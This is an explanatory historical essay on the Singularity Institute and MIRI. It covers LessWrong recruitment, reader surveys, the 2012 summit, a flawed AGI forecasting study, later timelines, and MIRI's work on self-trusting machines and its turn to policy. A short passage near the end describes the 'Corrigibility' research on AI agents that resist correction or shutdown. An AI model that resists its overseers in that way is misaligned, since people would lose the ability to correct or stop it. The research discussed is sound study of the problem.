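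Yudkowsky thought that people rejected the case for Friendly AI because of ordinary errors of judgement. To accept it, they had to care about billions of strangers and an event that has never happened, and people are bad at both. Bostrom had made the same point at the first summit, using an experiment on how much people would pay to save drowning birds. Yudkowsky said that AI research could not compete for support with a charity for cute kittens with rare diseases unless the audience already knew about these mistakes. He therefore planned to teach people about the mistakes first and bring up AI later.

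He did this on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006, in a long series of essays that readers call the Sequences. In February 2009 he used them to start LessWrong. By the end of that year the institute called the site "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many of its visiting fellows had first discovered it there. The statement comes from the institute's list of its own accomplishments, so it is not neutral, but the institute had no obvious reason to give the blog credit that belonged to its conference.

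Yudkowsky expected most of the rationalists he created to work on something else, and said that was fine because other causes would create rationalists who joined his. In the same essay he repeated a remark by the incoming president of "a certain organization", evidently Vassar, that it had not had much luck telling people "This is the best thing you can do", while the X Prize Foundation had done very well with rich people by telling them "Here is a cool thing you can do." The institute's equivalent was the summit, a weekend of talks about robots and long life.

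### The house in Santa Clara

The institute first took summer interns in 2008. The next advertisement, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, offered a summer near San Francisco with "some possibility of staying on thereafter". In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers lived and worked together in a big house in Santa Clara. That December, Salamon (2009) announced in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* that the institute would take people all year. It paid for their room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but gave them no other stipend. By 2011, a few were getting a small monthly allowance. A fellow cost about $1,000 a month.

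Salamon wanted people who got things done, aspired to rationality and cared passionately about existential risk. Her long list of further advantages included mathematical brilliance, a legal background, extraversion and experience running large events, but it did not mention a degree. She had noticed that self-doubt kept some capable people from applying, and wrote that this kind of timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it."

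Some fellows researched decision theory, which asks how an agent should choose, and anthropic inference, which asks what we can conclude from our existence as observers. They wrote papers on how fast AI might improve and what kinds of goals it might have. Much of the other work was publicity and upkeep, such as improving LessWrong's wiki, making videos and planning a popular book. Others worked on The Uncertain Future, a website that turned a visitor's estimates into a forecast of what AI would do over the next century. Staff told Karnofsky that by early 2011 the fellows were trying to model friendliness and thinking about why we see no sign of aliens, which might bear on humanity's own prospects.

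The fellowship and the summit supported each other. A Swedish software developer who spent five weeks of his holiday in the house in 2009 worked on the summit's website, among other things. The call for summer 2010, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, offered stays of a week to three months and said fellows would help at that August's summit. Fellows could also be useful just by being there. In 2010 one of them, Kaj Sotala, sat with Yudkowsky while he worked on his rationality book, and Yudkowsky broke his record for words written in a day.

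All three kinds of advertisement promised the company of smart people. Interns were promised "some of the best thinkers you'll ever meet". The institute contained "most of the smartest people I've ever met", according to the call for fellows. Lifeboat Foundation carried a pitch for the 2010 summit that described the audience as "among the smartest and most ambitious people you'll ever meet". This probably appealed more than a salary to a clever 20-year-old who knew nobody else interested in decision theory.

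The programme was a worse offer for anyone with a job or a family. One commenter on Salamon's call wrote that a month without pay would be difficult to manage. Former fellows who commented were delighted with the programme, and one had learned "a hell of a lot", but dissatisfied fellows were unlikely to complain under an advertisement for the next one.

### Amateurs or experts

In the LessWrong comments on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, another reader asked why the institute was recruiting from "a predominantly amateur talent pool" instead of approaching people at Google, Intel or IBM. Yudkowsky thought experience of building AI was not much help, because the people building it did not know what to write and were writing it anyway. He thought anyone intelligent who read LessWrong from start to finish should be able to dismiss the existing AGI projects. He named Goertzel's as one of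 them, though Goertzel was then, or had very recently been, the institute's director of research.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been thinking about decision theory for years, accepted much of this but thought Yudkowsky was recruiting the wrong way. Yudkowsky had put off properly writing up his new decision theory until he finished the rationality book. Dai thought a few good technical papers would attract brilliant people better than a popular book, even if the papers never appeared in a journal. He had once posted a design for a cryptographic system on a mailing list and his homepage, and it had collected more than eighty citations. But readers need enough detail to find any flaws in a theory, and Yudkowsky's existed only in outline. Donors who knew nothing about AI also had little to judge the institute by except its status, so Yudkowsky needed to take that status seriously.

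Dai seems to have been right, at least about the researchers. In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, somebody close to the institute admitted that it had no PhDs on its staff. Yudkowsky had by then spent several years on his blogs and his book, partly to recruit a team, and a critic pointed out that this had apparently not produced one full-time researcher on Friendly AI. Carl Shulman, who worked with the institute, answered that a growing number of talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing interest, and that some were taking doctorates in AI. But the institute had hardly any research team for them to join.

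### The Center for Applied Rationality

The fellows programme in its original form ended in March 2011, and a "Rationality Bootcamp" replaced it that summer. The teaching then moved to a separate organisation, which went by names such as "Rationality Org" until the institute announced in May 2012 that it would be called the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Salamon co-founded it with others, including Julia Galef, who spoke at the last summit on "Rationality and the Future". CFAR ran residential workshops of a few days on how to reason and make decisions, teaching in person what the Sequences had taught in writing.

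From 2015, CFAR and MIRI ran a summer programme that became a way into alignment research for mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* advertised the 2019 session, which lasted about two weeks and combined CFAR's lessons with MIRI's view of AI safety and several days of research.

Fellowships like the one in Santa Clara are now common in the field. Constellation's *Visiting Fellow* programme of 2025 offered three to six months in Berkeley with housing, weekday meals and travel. According to *Announcing* (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025), MIRI planned a fellowship for early 2026 that would pay $1,200 a week and be remote except for the first week. The similarity does not prove that these programmes derive from the Santa Clara one, since universities have had visiting fellows for centuries.

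### Who was reading

Scott Alexander, who later became the community's most popular writer, surveyed LessWrong's readers in 2009 and 2011. The answers are in *Survey Results* and *2011 Survey Results* (2011), respectively.

| | 2009 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 166 | 1,090 |
| Men | 160 (96%) | 972 (89%) |
| Women | 5 (3%) | 92 (8%) |
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Median age | 25 | 25 |
| Students | not reported | 470 (43%) |
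| In for-profit work | not reported | 417 (38%) |
| No degree yet | not reported | 418 (38%) |
| Bachelor's degree as highest | not reported | 400 (37%) |
| PhD | not reported | 65 (6%) |
| Computer scientists | not reported | 366 (34%) |
| Working in AI | not reported | 43 (4%) |
| Mathematicians | not reported | 15 (1%) |

The readers were young, male and good with computers. Their mean age had not risen in more than two years, so the newcomers must have been younger than the existing readers. Only 58 respondents were mathematicians or worked in AI, a small number for a site that was supposed to find AI researchers. But the institute was trying to recruit students, and nobody could tell in 2011 what the 470 students would go on to do.

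Both surveys are weakened by self-selection, since people chose whether to answer. At most half of the 2011 respondents can be shown to have posted on the site, because 165 had a score of zero for their contributions and another 406 skipped the question. At least 89 had never looked at the Sequences. The rise in the share of women may be real, but the two samples differ so much in size that it could also reflect who replied. Apart from one dip, turnout kept growing until it reached 3,083 in 2016, according to *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey*. The next survey drew about 300.

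The 2011 survey also covered how people had found the site. About 300 had followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias, 259 came from other blogs and 121 through a friend. Another 196, or 18%, came from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky had begun publishing in February 2010, in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist. Four of MIRI's larger donors in 2013 had also discovered it through the story. The story seems to have brought in far more readers than the first six summits, which *2011 Survey Results* does not mention as a source. Some readers who came through the summits may be among the hundred or so people whose answers it leaves out, and people who went to a summit but never read the blog would not have taken the survey.

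Not all of those readers shared the institute's main worry. Asked for the most likely great catastrophe, 194 chose an engineered pandemic and 180, or about 17%, chose an unfriendly AI. At the 2009 summit, 5% to 10% of the audience raised their hands for killer robots, but Thiel's question was so different that comparing the two percentages means little.

### What became of some of them

Jaan Tallinn is the institute's clearest success. He told Karnofsky in 2011 that it was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention. In their published conversation, Karnofsky doubted the staff's technical credentials, but Tallinn, who had been programming for most of his life, vouched for their intelligence. His account is strong evidence because he gave it before he had helped to found any organisation concerned with existential risk, so he was not reshaping his story in hindsight.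 But it is evidence of the institute's influence, not the summits', since he was already a donor when he first spoke at one.

In 2012 Tallinn helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Two years later he founded the Future of Life Institute in Boston with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and two doctoral students, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. In January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI researchers and people worried about AI. The reports from it finally won Karnofsky over.

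Tegmark later gave CFAR a good deal of credit for the Future of Life Institute, saying that four of its five founders had been to CFAR workshops. On his account, MIRI's recruiting mattered to the new organisation through those workshops. The evidence for a link to the 2011 summit is weaker. Tallinn and Tegmark both spoke at it, but their appearances there do not show that they made any plans. MIRI lists Tegmark's talk as "The future of life: a cosmic perspective", but the title may simply reflect his long-standing interest in the distant future of the universe.

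The evidence that the summits recruited Chris Olah is much weaker. He appeared at the 2012 summit in a session for Thiel Fellows, young people whom Thiel was paying $100,000 each to do something other than go to university. He later became a leader in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and a co-founder of Anthropic. Thiel had chosen him before then, so the money and the two free years deserve more credit than the session does. He may have met useful people at the summit, but his appearance on the programme doesn't show that he did.

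Amy Willey Labenz has the best-documented path through the institute. She arrived as an intern in September 2009, discovered the theft from its accounts that November, became its chief compliance officer in December and was chief operating officer by the following April. She produced the summits from 2010 to 2012 and later organised some years of EA Global, the main conference of the effective altruism movement. According to Timelines, EA Global took on some of the summit's characteristics. Many of the dates come from what she told the compiler in 2022, but people tend to remember their jobs and titles correctly. The summits themselves clearly gave her experience of running a large conference for people who want to save the world.

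Luke Muehlhauser went from blogger to director of the Singularity Institute in a few months. His site, Common Sense Atheism, sent LessWrong more readers than any other blog in the 2011 survey, though only 18. As an intern, he spent over a hundred hours working with everyone at the institute on its first strategic plan, as he recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. The institute then hired him as a researcher, and by November 2011 he was running it. His quick rise reflects the institute's openness to newcomers, and also how few experienced managers it had.

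The institute influenced some people it never hired. Nick Beckstead was a philosophy student at Rutgers when he reported that talking to the institute's staff had greatly helped his academic work. By 2016 he was leading Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI. His case shows how hard it was to find an evaluator who both understood the subject and had no history with the organisation.

There is no evidence that any of these people first encountered the institute's ideas in the audience at a summit. But according to Muehlhauser, the conference attracted the donor Tomer Kagan, so it may have been better at finding supporters than researchers.

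### Habits that travelled

LessWrong's readers put numbers on their beliefs. In the site's surveys, they estimated the probability that God exists, that aliens exist, and that humanity will reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. The average answer to the last was 73% in 2009 and 68% in 2011. Tallinn and Salamon similarly gave numbers for the risk from AI, and alignment researchers still ask each other for their estimates.

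In 2011 Alexander tested whether respondents' probabilities were reliable. He asked for the year in which Newton published the *Principia* and for the chance that the answer was within a set number of years of the correct date. If people are well calibrated, about 70% of the answers they give a 70% chance are right. Respondents were 34% confident on average and 42% of them were right, so the group was slightly underconfident. But 29% of those who said they were 100% certain were wrong. Nobody can check the estimates of human extinction this way, and after the 2009 survey one reader complained that many people had given probabilities above 99% "based on no good info".

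They also argued in public. In 2012, Karnofsky published his critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on the site of the people he was criticising. It opens with a comment from Muehlhauser, who had seen a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. Few charities would respond like that to someone advising donors against them. When Yudkowsky gave a gloomy podcast interview in 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope replied point by point on LessWrong and drew more than 200 comments. According to the EA Forum, the team behind the site became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 and took on other projects for the community. Arguing this way is fast and open to anyone, but no referee checks the work, and academics who don't read LessWrong can easily miss it.

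Members trusted self-taught people. Yudkowsky never went to college, and Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* described his writing as having "the arrogance of the autodidact", but treated this as part of his charm. When an 18-year-old who had just dropped out of high school asked what to learn to be useful, Salamon gave him some general advice and told him to email her about his own strengths. Outsiders, however, could not easily tell a neglected genius from a confident crank, which was a large part of Karnofsky's complaint. AI companies now hire some alignment researchers without doctorates, such as Olah, but LessWrong may have had little to do with this, since software companies have always hired self-taught programmers.

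### The charge of insularity

Critics have often called the rationalists a cult, or at least a clique. Tom Chivers, a British journalist trained in philosophy, examined that charge in *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). He read much of the community's online writing and interviewed many of its leading figures in person, though Yudkowsky would only answer technical questions by Skype. Reviewing the book on his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson praised Chivers for asking whether the ideas were true when most outsiders only asked whether the people were odd. By Aaronson's account, Chivers kept raising objections that would have refuted his hosts' beliefs if correct, and the hosts loved it.

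Aaronson had once found the community cultish himself. He answered the charge by saying that Scott Alexander, by then its most prominent member, was full of doubts and qualifications and was "perhaps the least culty cult leader in human history". He also pointed to the research that people worried about AI had begun to publish, and noted that his former student Paul Christiano had left quantum computing to join them. But he was not a neutral judge, because Alexander had defended him at length during a painful online quarrel in 2014, which Aaronson listed among his reasons for moving closer to the group. One of his readers called this a strange reason to join an intellectual movement, though a good one to join a social club.

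In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities of the wider community that grew up later: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other in this community because the same forums and organisations do both. That is a fair description of LessWrong in 2009, when a good post contributed to decision theory and also advertised the house in Santa Clara. This overlap does not make the community's conclusions wrong, and universities have a similar one, since they teach the people who will later judge their work.

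The first comments on the 2009 survey were about how alike the members were. One reader worried that engineers are unusually prone to junk science, and a woman who had known she was in a minority was dismayed to learn that only 3% of respondents were women. In that year's call for applicants, Salamon counted it as an advantage to differ from the typical LessWrong reader, since someone different might notice something the rest had missed.

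A love of argument is only a partial defence, because people who argue constantly can still share the assumptions that matter. When Alexander compared his two surveys, most of the average probabilities had barely changed, although the second had more than six times as many respondents. He took this as a sign that the figures represented what rationalists in general believed, but it could equally mean that the site kept attracting the same kind of person. Another reader analysed 822 of the 2011 responses and found that people with stronger ties to the community, measured by their time there, their reading and their score on the site, were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the greatest danger. The Sequences may have persuaded them, as Yudkowsky intended, or the readers who were never persuaded may have left, which would not show up in a survey of those who stayed.

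## The last summit in 2012 and the turn to mathematics

The seventh summit, on 13 and 14 October 2012, was the last. Within eight weeks, the Singularity Institute had held its first week-long workshop on mathematical logic and sold the conference. Over the next few months it changed its name and gave up most of its outreach to work on the theory of self-improving machines. Its researchers were preparing for AI that reasons by proof, while a very different kind of AI was beginning to succeed.

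### The programme

An advertisement for the event, in Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit San Francisco, Oct 13/14* (2012), listed robotics and regenerative medicine ahead of AI. The talks at the Nob Hill Masonic Center were just as varied. According to MIRI's list, Kurzweil spoke on how to create a mind, Vinge on who was afraid of first movers, the psychologist Steven Pinker on the history of violence, and the science writer Carl Zimmer on viruses.

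Several sessions dealt with human judgement, a favourite subject on LessWrong. Julia Galef spoke about rationality, and the animal scientist Temple Grandin about how differently people think. The organisers opened the second day with a live interview of Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on errors of judgement (transcribed in *Economist Daniel Kahneman, the Pioneer of Heuristics*, 2012). Yudkowsky had spoken at five of the first six summits but does not appear on the 2012 speaker list.

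### Always twenty years away

Later that day, Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's research group, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how good people are at predicting when AGI will come. Speakers had been giving dates at the summits since 2006. Armstrong (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, showed the audience a forecast that AGI was 15 to 25 years away and asked them to guess who had made it. Various people had made that forecast that year, and others had been making it for well over 25 years.

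Armstrong first explained why AGI forecasts were likely to be poor. Research on expert judgement finds that experts do well when they agree, when they can split a problem into parts and, above all, when they get feedback. Nobody had built an AGI, so forecasters had no way to learn from their mistakes.

He also distinguished grind from insight. Grind is work that gets done if enough people keep at it, such as making the next Hollywood blockbuster, and past projects are a fair guide to how long it takes. Insight is much harder to predict. He gave the example of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on the prime numbers. Many forecasters extrapolated Moore's law to the year when a computer would match some property of the brain, and expected AGI that year. Building the computer is grind, but these forecasters did not explain how anyone would get from the computer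 to AGI.

Armstrong then turned to the evidence, which he had analysed with Kaj Sotala, one of the institute's visiting fellows of 2010. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, explain that two researchers for the institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year for human-level AI:

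- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- If the source reported the views of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If the forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or stronger AI, he used it without correction, because there were about as many of one as of the other.

These rules involve some judgement. "Within thirty years" could mean a range or a deadline, and the two readings give dates 15 years apart. Armstrong put the data online and encouraged people to make their own estimates.

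The predicted dates varied widely, and forecasts were often 50 years apart. Of the 62 predictions that the study attributed to experts, 21 (34%) said AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 attributed to non-experts (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and were perhaps guessing in the same way.

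The clustering is noticeable but modest. If forecasters had spread their dates evenly over the next 50 years, a fifth of the dates would have fallen in any ten-year window, rather than about a third. The paper calls the clustering weak evidence.

The study found no support for the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

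Armstrong begged the audience to be less certain. When a questioner asked whether that meant expecting AGI later, he said it could also come sooner, since a crucial insight might arrive tomorrow. His own 80% range was 5 to 100 years, which made people laugh.

He had more respect for a philosophical prediction that he called the "Omohundro-Yudkowsky thesis", which says that highly intelligent AGIs will generally behave dangerously. He thought this too strong and weakened it to the claim that many designs could behave dangerously in unexpected ways. He concluded that AGI programmers should have to convince moderate sceptics that their design is safe, or explain why they are going ahead if they can't. This part of the talk has aged well because the weaker claim doesn't depend on when AGI arrives or how its makers build it.

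### A misread spreadsheet

The finding about experts was a mistake that went unnoticed for over three years. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a forecasting project that MIRI had helped to fund, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) worked out that the study had used a column about forecasting methods instead. That column marked predictions that relied on "expert authority", meaning either an expert's unexplained intuition or an outsider's trust in experts. It marked 62 predictions, the same as the study's number of experts.

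As a result, Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons each time. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who worked on AGI, counted as non-experts. In a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) confirmed that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about what the data meant. He was embarrassed, but pointed out that Grace could find the error only because they had published their data.

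Armstrong sorted the forecasts again for Grace's article, this time by what the forecasters did.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, though some are tiny. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and other doubtful entries and added some missing forecasts, leaving 65. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. People who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it, so the field would attract optimists even if they were wrong, and the earlier median doesn't show that AGI researchers knew something the others had missed.

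AI Impacts also found that public forecasts predicted AGI roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did. People who expect AGI in 20 years are probably more likely to write about it than people who expect it in 200, so the database makes the experts of the time look more optimistic than they were.

Two of the study's findings held up. Most groups still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, and forecasters' ages had almost no correlation with how soon they expected AI. The claim that experts and laypeople give the same forecasts did not hold up, though nobody has shown from these data that the experts were more accurate, because most of the predicted dates have not yet passed.

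### The forecasts of 2026

Some forecasters still put AGI about 20 years away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel answered questions in April and May about AI that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, expected it in 2047. These dates are 24 and 21 years after the survey, both inside Armstrong's window.

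Other forecasts put AGI much sooner. In February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In 2020, their median forecast was 50 years away. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that an AI good enough to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down.

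The definitions differ, and an AI that can do AI research might come well before one that can do everybody's office work. Even so, experts still disagree about as badly as Armstrong would expect. Unlike in 2012, forecasters now get some feedback, because AI passes milestones every few months and people can score the predictions.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most forecasters were too cautious. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class. AI seems to have solved one in September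 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Armstrong was right that insight is hard to predict, since almost nobody foresaw this progress in mathematics. But AI has blurred his distinction, because developers can now obtain some mathematical insights by spending more on computing. That makes the "Moore's law, hence AGI" argument slightly more plausible than it looked. The median date in Armstrong's original database was 2030, which now seems quite reasonable.

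His warning about overconfidence still applies, including to people who expect AGI soon. Lifland and colleagues now think a speed-up in AI research has already happened. They admit that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave it under a 4% chance, and they responded by moving their dates a long way. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, a 2026 LessWrong post, tracks individual forecasters and shows that in 2023 and 2024 most moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 most moved them later. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. People whose dates swing this much should probably give wider ranges.

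### The sale and the new name

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University announced that it had bought the summit. Kurzweil had co-founded this Silicon Valley school to teach entrepreneurs and executives about fast-changing technology. The school also bought the institute's name and web address, so on 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Joshua Fox, a supporter, welcomed the sale. Timelines quotes his remark that the summit was "always off-topic" for the institute and fitted Singularity University better. The 2012 programme supports him, since only one talk title on MIRI's list, Muehlhauser's "The Singularity, Promise and Peril", clearly refers to danger from AI. Someone who wanted the institute to solve a technical problem could reasonably object to its chief operating officer booking speakers on genomics. The institute's accounts suggest that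 the sale also brought in money for the research.

MIRI's archive page still describes the summit in the present tense, as an annual conference that MIRI and Singularity University produce together, so the two organizations may have planned to continue it. According to Timelines, Singularity University did not continue the tradition.

MIRI changed the purpose stated in its tax filings again in 2013. The new purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", by doing research, raising awareness and advising people. Building such an intelligence, which had been the institute's whole plan in 2000, was now last on the list, to be done only "as necessary".

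On 13 April 2013 Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. The second workshop on "Logic, Probability, and Reflection" was under way by then. It lasted three weeks, and two more workshops had taken place by September.

That October, Karnofsky, who had argued against funding the institute the year before, asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to explain its strategy. MIRI (2014) published the transcript. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". Muehlhauser said that other groups, such as CFAR and the Future of Humanity Institute, could now do the teaching and strategy work, and that technical work impressed academics more and attracted cleverer people. He also expected that trying to design a safe system would reveal things about the danger that nobody could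 learn "from a philosopher's chair".

### Can a machine trust its successor?

One problem at the workshops came from the idea of an intelligence explosion. An AI that is going to replace itself with a better version should first check that the new version is safe. The obvious way to make a very careful check is to prove that it is safe, but a theorem of logic is an obstacle to such a proof.

Imagine a machine, A, that takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. Its proofs use a fixed set of axioms and rules, T, which includes ordinary arithmetic. A wants to build B, a faster machine that follows the same policy with the same T. It can't check B's actions one by one, because a slower machine can't foresee everything a faster one will do. It needs a general argument:

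1. B will do something only if B has proved in T that it is safe.
2. If T proves that something is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore everything B does will be safe.

A's policy requires it to prove line 2 using T, which causes a problem even though A already relies on T for its own decisions. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, applies to such proofs. It states that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P", then T can prove P itself.

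The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, a trick invented by Kurt Gödel. Assume that T can prove "if T proves P, then P". Then:

1. Construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P".
2. Suppose T proves L. T can also verify that proof, so it proves "T proves L". Putting the two together, it proves P. So if T proves L, T proves P.
3. By our assumption, if T proves P, then P. Combined with step 2, this gives: if T proves L, then P.
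4. But that is exactly what L means. All the reasoning so far can be carried out inside T, so T has proved L.
5. T can verify that it has proved L. With step 3, it follows that P.

P could be any statement, such as "releasing this virus is safe". If A can prove line 2 of its argument for that action, then by Löb's theorem it can also prove that releasing the virus is safe. The same holds for every other action. A can therefore justify trusting B in this way only if its own rules already let it prove that every action is safe, which would make its proofs of safety worthless.

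Giving A an extra axiom, "whatever T proves is true", and letting B use plain T partly solves the problem, because A can then approve B. But B lacks the extra axiom, so it can't approve a successor that uses T and would have to build one with still weaker rules. A machine that starts with 100 such axioms can approve a chain of 100 successors, each able to prove less than the one before, whereas a self-improving machine needs successors that can prove more.

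People don't have this difficulty, because they trust arithmetic without demanding a proof that it is reliable. At the first workshop, in November 2012, participants including the young computer scientist Paul Christiano tried to give machines a similar trust by replacing certainty with probability. They found a way for a system to have almost accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. Take a sentence S that means "the system gives S a probability below 50%". If the system gave S 40%, it would conclude that S is true and have to give it 100%. If it gave S 60%, it would conclude that S is false and have to give it 0%. The only stable answer is exactly 50%. The system avoids a contradiction because it knows its own probabilities only to within a tiny margin, so it can't tell whether the probability it gives S is below 50%.

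This was an advance in logic, but it did not give a machine a usable way to approve its successor. MIRI's researchers kept working on related problems for years. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's reviewers examined five of their results, and the one that clearly impressed them dealt with this kind of self-reference. According to Open Philanthropy, the other four were about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to prove or disprove. MIRI thought the newest of these, "logical induction", was better than its earlier work.

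### Deep learning arrives

In the same autumn as the last summit, a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in which programs identify objects in photographs. Each program got five guesses per picture. All five guesses were wrong for about 15% of pictures with AlexNet, against 26% with the runner-up. AlexNet had some 60 million adjustable numbers, which it had learned from examples. Language models are also neural networks, with many more such numbers.

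MIRI's mathematics describes these systems poorly. A neural network doesn't look for a proof before it acts, and its designers never write down its goal. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only for machines that do need a proof, and no leading developer builds those. To find out whether a new model is safe, a developer has to test it or look inside it, and MIRI's theorems don't help with either.

In the 2013 discussion, MIRI's Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". But he and Yudkowsky thought that a safe AI would need a different design from the start, like autopilot software. Yudkowsky was willing to include a learned vision system as one part of a Friendly AI, but he was much more pessimistic about adding safety to a big AI that had already been built.

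Amodei and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who had joined the discussion, were not persuaded. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work was done on safety, the later in the process developers could add it. He also doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Amodei asked why an AI should be dangerous if nobody fully understood its vision system but the AI could understand that system's limits.

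Yudkowsky's best answer was that an AI that passes its tests may still fail when its context changes. A policy may work 10,000 times in simulation and fail the first time in the real world, because the simulated trials did not sample real-world conditions. Becoming superintelligent would change the AI's context more than anything the designers could have tested. This is still a strong objection to relying on tests, and it applies to neural networks as much as to any other AI.

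MIRI was therefore betting more on having enough time than on a particular kind of AI. Its mathematics could help only if a very careful group was in a position to build the first AGI and could wait for the theory. Yudkowsky said of one kind of badly designed system that "an additional 50 years of research" might make it useful. The companies that took the lead did not wait for the theory, and they added safety measures to whatever systems worked.

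The bet was defensible in 2013. One success at recognising photographs did not prove that neural networks would lead to AGI, and hardly anyone else was working on the theory of safe self-improvement. MIRI's slow adjustment is harder to defend. It did not announce a research agenda for machine learning until May 2016, three and a half years after AlexNet and two months after DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players. By then, other researchers had begun to work on the safety of machine learning systems.

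### From proofs to politics

MIRI became steadily more pessimistic about its own work. In 2017 it began a new research programme and kept most of the results secret. In December 2020, months after Open Philanthropy had awarded it $7.7 million, MIRI told its supporters that the programme had largely failed, because Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the executive director, no longer had enough hope in it. This judgment applied to the work begun in 2017, not to the earlier mathematics, but MIRI had no other plan that its leaders expected to succeed.

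In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had shifted its priorities to policy and public communication. It judged that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed in time, and called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It continued some technical research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction.

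MIRI had returned to the outreach it gave up in 2013, with a simpler message. The summits had covered both hopes and fears about AI, along with topics such as regenerative medicine, while the book's demand is that governments stop AI development. MIRI might not have done better by continuing the summits instead of turning to mathematics, since it is not clear that ten more years of conferences headlined by Kurzweil would have prepared anyone to support a halt.

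The theoretical work still has a reasonable defence. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI in 2016 partly because few others were approaching the problem this way, and it thought a field with one dominant method needed people looking for ways it could fail. It also found that MIRI had helped other researchers get started. Christiano, who had thought about the problem longest of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. He had also worked with MIRI, which may have biased him or given him a better understanding of the research.

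Some of the questions have outlasted the methods. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky, Armstrong and Benja Fallenstein published "Corrigibility", a paper on how to design an agent that does not resist when people correct it or switch it off. They tried to remove the incentive to resist, which Omohundro had described in 2007, and showed why some natural solutions fail. They did not find a complete solution, but alignment researchers who work on neural networks still use the term "corrigibility" and worry about the problem.

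AI has also become much better at mathematics. In 2013, a well-stated open problem took someone with rare skills years to solve. In 2026, an AI might solve it in days, so stating the right problems is more valuable than it was. But an AI can only answer the question it is given, and developers may learn little about their actual models from a theorem about idealised agents.

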